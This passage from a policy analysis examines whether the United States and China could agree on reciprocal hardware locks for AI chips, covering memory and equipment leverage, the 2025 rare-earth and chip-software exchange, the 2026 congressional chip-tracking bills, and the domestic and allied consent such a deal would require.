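**Foreign chips.** The United States could sell China chips that need an American signature to run. If China bought a million H200s on those terms, it would have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and Washington could switch off the 36% it had sold. China would still have the 1.8 million it already had. The sales would help more if they led Chinese companies to buy fewer Ascend chips, but Beijing might discourage the purchases for that reason.

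Cutting off the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei still uses might reduce its production by roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, but unlike a lock, it wouldn't affect chips already running. Using the memory to reward locking might work better. Suppliers could deliver HBM to a Chinese packaging plant in small lots, sending each one only after inspectors had counted the locked chips made with the last. Huawei would then have a reason to fit locks and admit inspectors every month. South Korea would have to agree, because its companies make most of this memory.

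**Machines.** ASML could service SMIC's machines on similar terms. Withdrawing its engineers would probably reduce output more slowly than withholding memory, but it would affect every chip those machines print, including chips that use Chinese memory.

**Materials.** China has most of the leverage here because it dominates the supply of rare earths. As a concession, it could ship several years' supply to warehouses in the United States. Washington could easily check what had arrived, and Beijing couldn't take it back. The stockpile would protect American factories against a cut-off but wouldn't limit Chinese chips, so at best it would compensate for the missing lock.

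**Access to AI models** could also be part of a deal. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest offering states subsidised access to advanced models if they agree not to develop their own. This might suit countries far behind the frontier. China would be giving up an industry it has spent years trying to make independent, so it would want a great deal in return.

### The 2025 exchange of software for rare earths

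In 2025 the two governments made a trade that shows how such substitutes might work. In April China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three main suppliers. Negotiators met in London in June and agreed to ease both sets of controls. Chinese magnet exports more than doubled between May and June, and in early July the United States lifted the software restrictions.

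The exchange was a successful matched batch on a small scale. It was quick and easy to check, since companies knew within weeks whether they were getting magnets and software, and neither government had to admit inspectors.

But each government mostly gave back what it had recently taken away. Huawei's designers got their software back, and China didn't agree to make fewer chips or open up a factory. The calm lasted only until late September, when Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. Mutual dependence had led them to compromise twice, but it hadn't stopped either from using its leverage again.

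Each time one side restricts supplies, it also gives the other a reason to find new suppliers. In July 2025, about a week after the software sales resumed, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and to guarantee it a minimum price. The software restrictions gave Chinese chip designers a similar reason to switch to domestic tools, even less advanced ones. The value of a threat to cut off supplies is roughly the monthly damage multiplied by the number of months needed to replace them, and both numbers fall as domestic production grows.

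Judging by the memory figures, this could happen by the end of 2028. If the number of Ascend chips using Chinese HBM grew in line with CXMT's expected expansion, it would rise from Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 in 2026 to about 800,000 a year by then. That is slightly more than the total number of Ascend chips expected to use HBM from any source in 2026. Foreign supplies would still be useful because Huawei will want more memory by then, but losing them would no longer cut its output below the 2026 level.

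If Washington wants to offer Huawei memory in exchange for locks on its chips, it therefore has perhaps two years in which Huawei would find the offer hard to refuse. Chips locked during that time could stay locked after Huawei no longer needed the memory, provided the locks kept working.

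## Winning consent at home and among allies

A president who wanted to trade memory for locks in those two years would need help from Congress, the chip companies and several allies. Congress has so far taken up a much narrower idea, tracking American chips after companies sell them abroad. A reciprocal lock would be far more to ask for because it would let China stop chips inside the United States.

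### The chip measures in the defence bill

The tracking rule is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The current text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The House could vote on it within days, according to 中财网's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The chip measures weren't yet law on 9 December, but the bill containing them is very likely to pass.

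The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced American chips that companies export or move around abroad. The mechanism would have to reveal whether somebody had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose periodic audits, location signals or another method, as Rehman explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits might not be surprise audits, so owners could move incriminating chips before inspectors arrived. That seems right, given reports of companies setting up data centres just to pass an inspection.

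The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres. РИА Новости's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) quotes a clause in the defence bill that would limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Lawmakers are therefore willing to fix the ratio of Chinese to American chip supplies by law, but they chose this ratio to protect the American lead, and a lock would put part of that lead under Chinese control.

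The text also includes the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, despite a report that week that it might wait until 2027.

Chip companies have lost influence over these bills. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to get a similar measure removed from the defence bill. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were again asking the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). But on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed.

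### Industry's objections and Nvidia's tracking tool

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it for confirmation. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, so his account is fairly weak evidence on its own.

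Nvidia's later actions support it. On 30 November the company said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to the sites, as Udinmwen reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence a year earlier as a way for customers to monitor their own chips, so the tool became mandatory more because of a scandal and a summons to Congress than because of an engineering breakthrough.

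That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants chips to report on their use. It is much weaker evidence about locks, because a lock between rival states has to withstand attacks by a government's laboratories, whereas Fleet Intelligence only has to catch smugglers.

Foster's next bill, which he plans to introduce in the new year, would come closer to a lock. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and a licence check before a chip could connect.

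| Measure | Chips covered | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence rule | Nvidia chips at neoclouds outside the US | Reports a chip's identity and location | Nvidia, with audits by the Commerce Department |
| Chip Security Act | Advanced American chips abroad | Shows whether somebody has diverted a chip | The Commerce Department |
| Foster's planned bill | Advanced GPUs | Keeps an unlicensed chip from connecting | Presumably an American authority |
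| Reciprocal lock | Chips in both countries | Stops a chip when its licence runs out | The rival government, alone or jointly |

If Foster's bill passed, American companies would have to build most of what a reciprocal lock needs, including licence checks in the chips and a service that issues the licences. Adding a second signature would then be a fairly small engineering job. But the political difference would still be enormous, and the bill might make Beijing harder to persuade because it would make China's accusations in the H20 dispute look more reasonable.

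### What both parties said on 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December about smuggled chips and the company's dealings with Megaspeed. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott says that AI is a race someone will win and that the United States cannot sit it out. He says that if advanced chips were going to China, that door must be locked and "the key must be thrown away".

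Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was just as firm about China. She backs all three chip bills and said she hadn't met an American of either party who wanted to let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. Senators from both parties also rejected Huang's explanation that bad actors in a complex supply chain were to blame, according to Touchberry's *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (2026).

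The two leaders differed more on AI at home. Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. Scott wants American companies to lead the world, but also asked whether they could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Their positions might leave some room for a law requiring American data centres to report on their chips to the American government, but less for one requiring reports to Beijing.

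The hearing was about smuggling, so it is indirect evidence on a reciprocal lock, but it shows how an opponent would attack one. Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) that Huang conceded people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia's board is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, according to IANS. A senator who proposed giving China a key that month would have had to explain why sharing control of the remaining chips was the right response to smuggling.

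### Who supports restraint on American AI

The boldest proposal for restraint is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason magazine reported in November. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

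The Sanders–Casar bill would restrain American developers through American law, and Congress could lift the restraint without China's signature. That makes the bill easier to defend at home than a lock with a foreign key, but less reassuring to a rival that worries about what a later Congress might do. A lock's supporters can still cite the bill as evidence that some elected officials will accept a slower American programme. It would be harder to win over politicians who, like Vice President Vance, worry that China wouldn't slow down too.

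The public favours restraint more than Scott's opening statement suggests. Newsroom America describes growing opposition to AI and data centres before the 2026 midterm elections, and says that technology leaders badly misjudged it when they gathered at the White House to endorse the president's AI agenda. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five American adults wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed AI development. But a voter can oppose a nearby data centre and support safety rules while still objecting to a Chinese veto. Anyone planning a lock would want a poll that measured support for the veto itself, both with and without matching locks on Chinese chips.

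### How the bargain looks from Beijing

When news came in July that the three chip bills would be added to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States should stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and respect free trade (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Liu was talking about export controls, but after the H20 dispute Beijing would probably see an American-designed lock in much the same way.

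The controls also strengthen the argument for Chinese self-sufficiency. If Congress can cut off foreign chips and machines, Chinese officials have good reason to protect Huawei's supply chain from any American influence. A lock with an American key would bring some of that influence back. Beijing might accept this in exchange for a real veto over American computing, but it seems unlikely to do so for a small American pilot or a promise that the next president could withdraw.

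China admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and to some civilian nuclear sites, but it has been much more guarded about nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have long argued that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut first, and Chinese strategists have argued that openness is more dangerous for the side with fewer weapons. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

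The same reasoning would apply fairly easily to chips. The United States has far more of them, so Beijing could ask it to lock its chips first and lock more of them, while resisting inspections that might reveal how weak SMIC's production was. International inspectors would probably have a better chance of being admitted than American ones. The talks could also stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some Chinese scientists have been more open to verification. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in calling for work on ways to verify AI safety claims, including those of other states. They named mechanisms on AI chips as one possible method. This is good evidence that respected Chinese experts will discuss the subject with foreigners, but weak evidence about the government, since they called for research and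 didn't commit anyone to accept a lock.

The two governments began talking in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in a December article on the AI arms race, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

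These talks matter mostly because they give the governments somewhere to raise harder subjects. Both sides can endorse human control of AI with little sacrifice, because it would leave each government's own people in charge of its systems. A lock would give some of that control to the other government. The incident channel is probably the more useful start, because officials who have used it to sort out a false alarm might later trust each other's reports about chips.

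### Whose consent the lock would need

The last column of the table is an inference from each party's interests.

| Party | What it could block | What it might want in return |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | A treaty, funding, or a law that makes companies fit locks | Matching Chinese locks and an American right to leave |
| The military | Locks on chips used for defence and intelligence | An exemption or its own unlocked reserve |
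| Cloud firms | Access to their data centres and work on installed chips | Payment for downtime, long licences and protection from lawsuits |
| Chip designers | The engineering work and outside review of their designs | Payment, protection for trade secrets and sales to China |
| Taiwan | Fitting and inspecting locks at TSMC | Neutral inspectors and firmer American support |
| The Netherlands | Conditional servicing of SMIC's machines by ASML | Permission to keep selling to and servicing China |
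| South Korea | Deliveries of HBM as a reward for Chinese locks | Lawful access to the Chinese market |

The Dutch and the South Koreans may be the easiest allies to win over, because the bargain could let their companies earn more in China than they can now. Recent changes to the MATCH Act also help a little. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission, which would leave room for conditional servicing. But the Dutch government might resent having to ask Washington each time ASML sent an engineer.

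Taiwan's consent would be much harder to win. It might agree in return for security guarantees, but those would anger Beijing. Chinese inspectors, who might help win Beijing's consent, would alarm Taiwan. Neutral inspectors would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because a Chinese key would still give Beijing more power over the United States during a blockade of the island.

The exemption that the military would want in return for its support could also spoil the bargain. If the deal exempted just 5% of American computing power, the exempt chips would have almost as much as all the AI chips on Chinese territory. They could serve as part of the reserve that the United States needs anyway. But Beijing would object to military chips more than to almost any others, since it fears an AI-enabled attack. It would more readily accept a reserve held by a civilian agency, though the Pentagon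 would find that harder to accept.

The fight over the defence bill shows that cloud firms and chip designers have less power to refuse than they did a year ago. Nvidia now says it has confidence in Congress to set limits on exports. Companies would still fight a lock far harder than a tracking rule, because a data centre that might be shut off in a diplomatic dispute is worth less to its customers and lenders. They could probably accept a lock with long licences and a fallback for essential services.

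### Whether a lock could ever pass

The argument that a unilateral lock can never pass rests on the positions of both parties. Even Warren, who wants to restrain AI, wants to keep American chips and chipmaking machines away from China, so it is hard to see who would vote to give China a veto while Chinese chips stayed unlocked. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 could block it if all 100 voted. Feith, a former White House official, told the same committee in June that export controls were important for preserving American advantages, and a lock would give up some of those advantages.

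The evidence for this is strong for the current Congress but weak for "never". The chip bills show how fast the politics can change, since companies got a weaker set of rules removed in 2025 but could not keep a tougher set out in 2026. The case is also weaker against reciprocal locks, because a senator who wants to limit Chinese computing would at least get an agreement that could stop Ascend chips, which no export control can do once Huawei has made them.

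**A serious accident** might make a lock possible. If an AI system caused mass deaths or nearly started a war, voters might care more about preventing another accident than about keeping a lead. There is moderate evidence that shocks produce new rules quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed by September on a convention for early warning of nuclear accidents. The Megaspeed scandal also seems to have helped the chip bills through their last stage, although their supporters had been pushing them for more than a year.

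Neither example involved anything close to foreign control. After Chernobyl, governments promised to warn one another of accidents but kept command of their own reactors. The Megaspeed scandal made Congress stricter towards China, and an AI accident could do the same if Americans blamed a Chinese system. An accident that seemed to be nobody's fault, or both countries' fault, would build more support for a reciprocal lock. The evidence that an accident would lead to a Chinese-held key is therefore weak, and planning around an accident would be reckless anyway. It would be more useful to have a tested design ready in case one happens.

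A small, reversible lock would require a much smaller concession from Congress. A pilot on 0.1% of American computing would cover about 30,000 H100-equivalents. China could match that with less than 2% of the chips on its territory. If Beijing misused its key, the United States would lose the use of one modest cluster. Supporters could describe the pilot as a test of whether China would admit inspectors and fit working locks.

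Opponents would reply that even a pilot would let Chinese engineers learn about the security of American chips, and that it would set a precedent. The two sides could partly answer the first objection by using a new guarantee processor with a public design. The pilot would indeed set a precedent, which is why supporters would want it. The political evidence is thin. Congress's acceptance of tracking makes a reporting-only pilot look plausible, but support for tracking chips in Malaysia is weak evidence of how members would vote on a Chinese-held key to chips in Virginia.

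Executive action has the best evidence behind it, at least for speed. The administration changed chip controls twice without waiting for a vote in Congress. In January it allowed H200 sales to China, while many in Congress wanted tighter controls. On 16 November it tightened them with rules that stopped Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they couldn't buy, as McGuire explains.

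A president might start with chips the government already owns, such as those at a national laboratory, since no cloud firm would have to agree. There is much less evidence that a president could hand over a key to private chips. American arms-control law, dating from 1961, requires a treaty or further legislation before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would argue over whether this covers AI chips. Congress could also refuse to fund the project, as it has since 2011 for most direct cooperation between NASA and China. The AI Overwatch Act, with its 30-day window for blocking chip licences, suggests that members already distrust the president's discretion over chips and China.

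A small pilot on government chips could probably survive those obstacles. The next president could end it as easily as the current one started it, which would reassure Congress but give Beijing good reason to offer very little in return.
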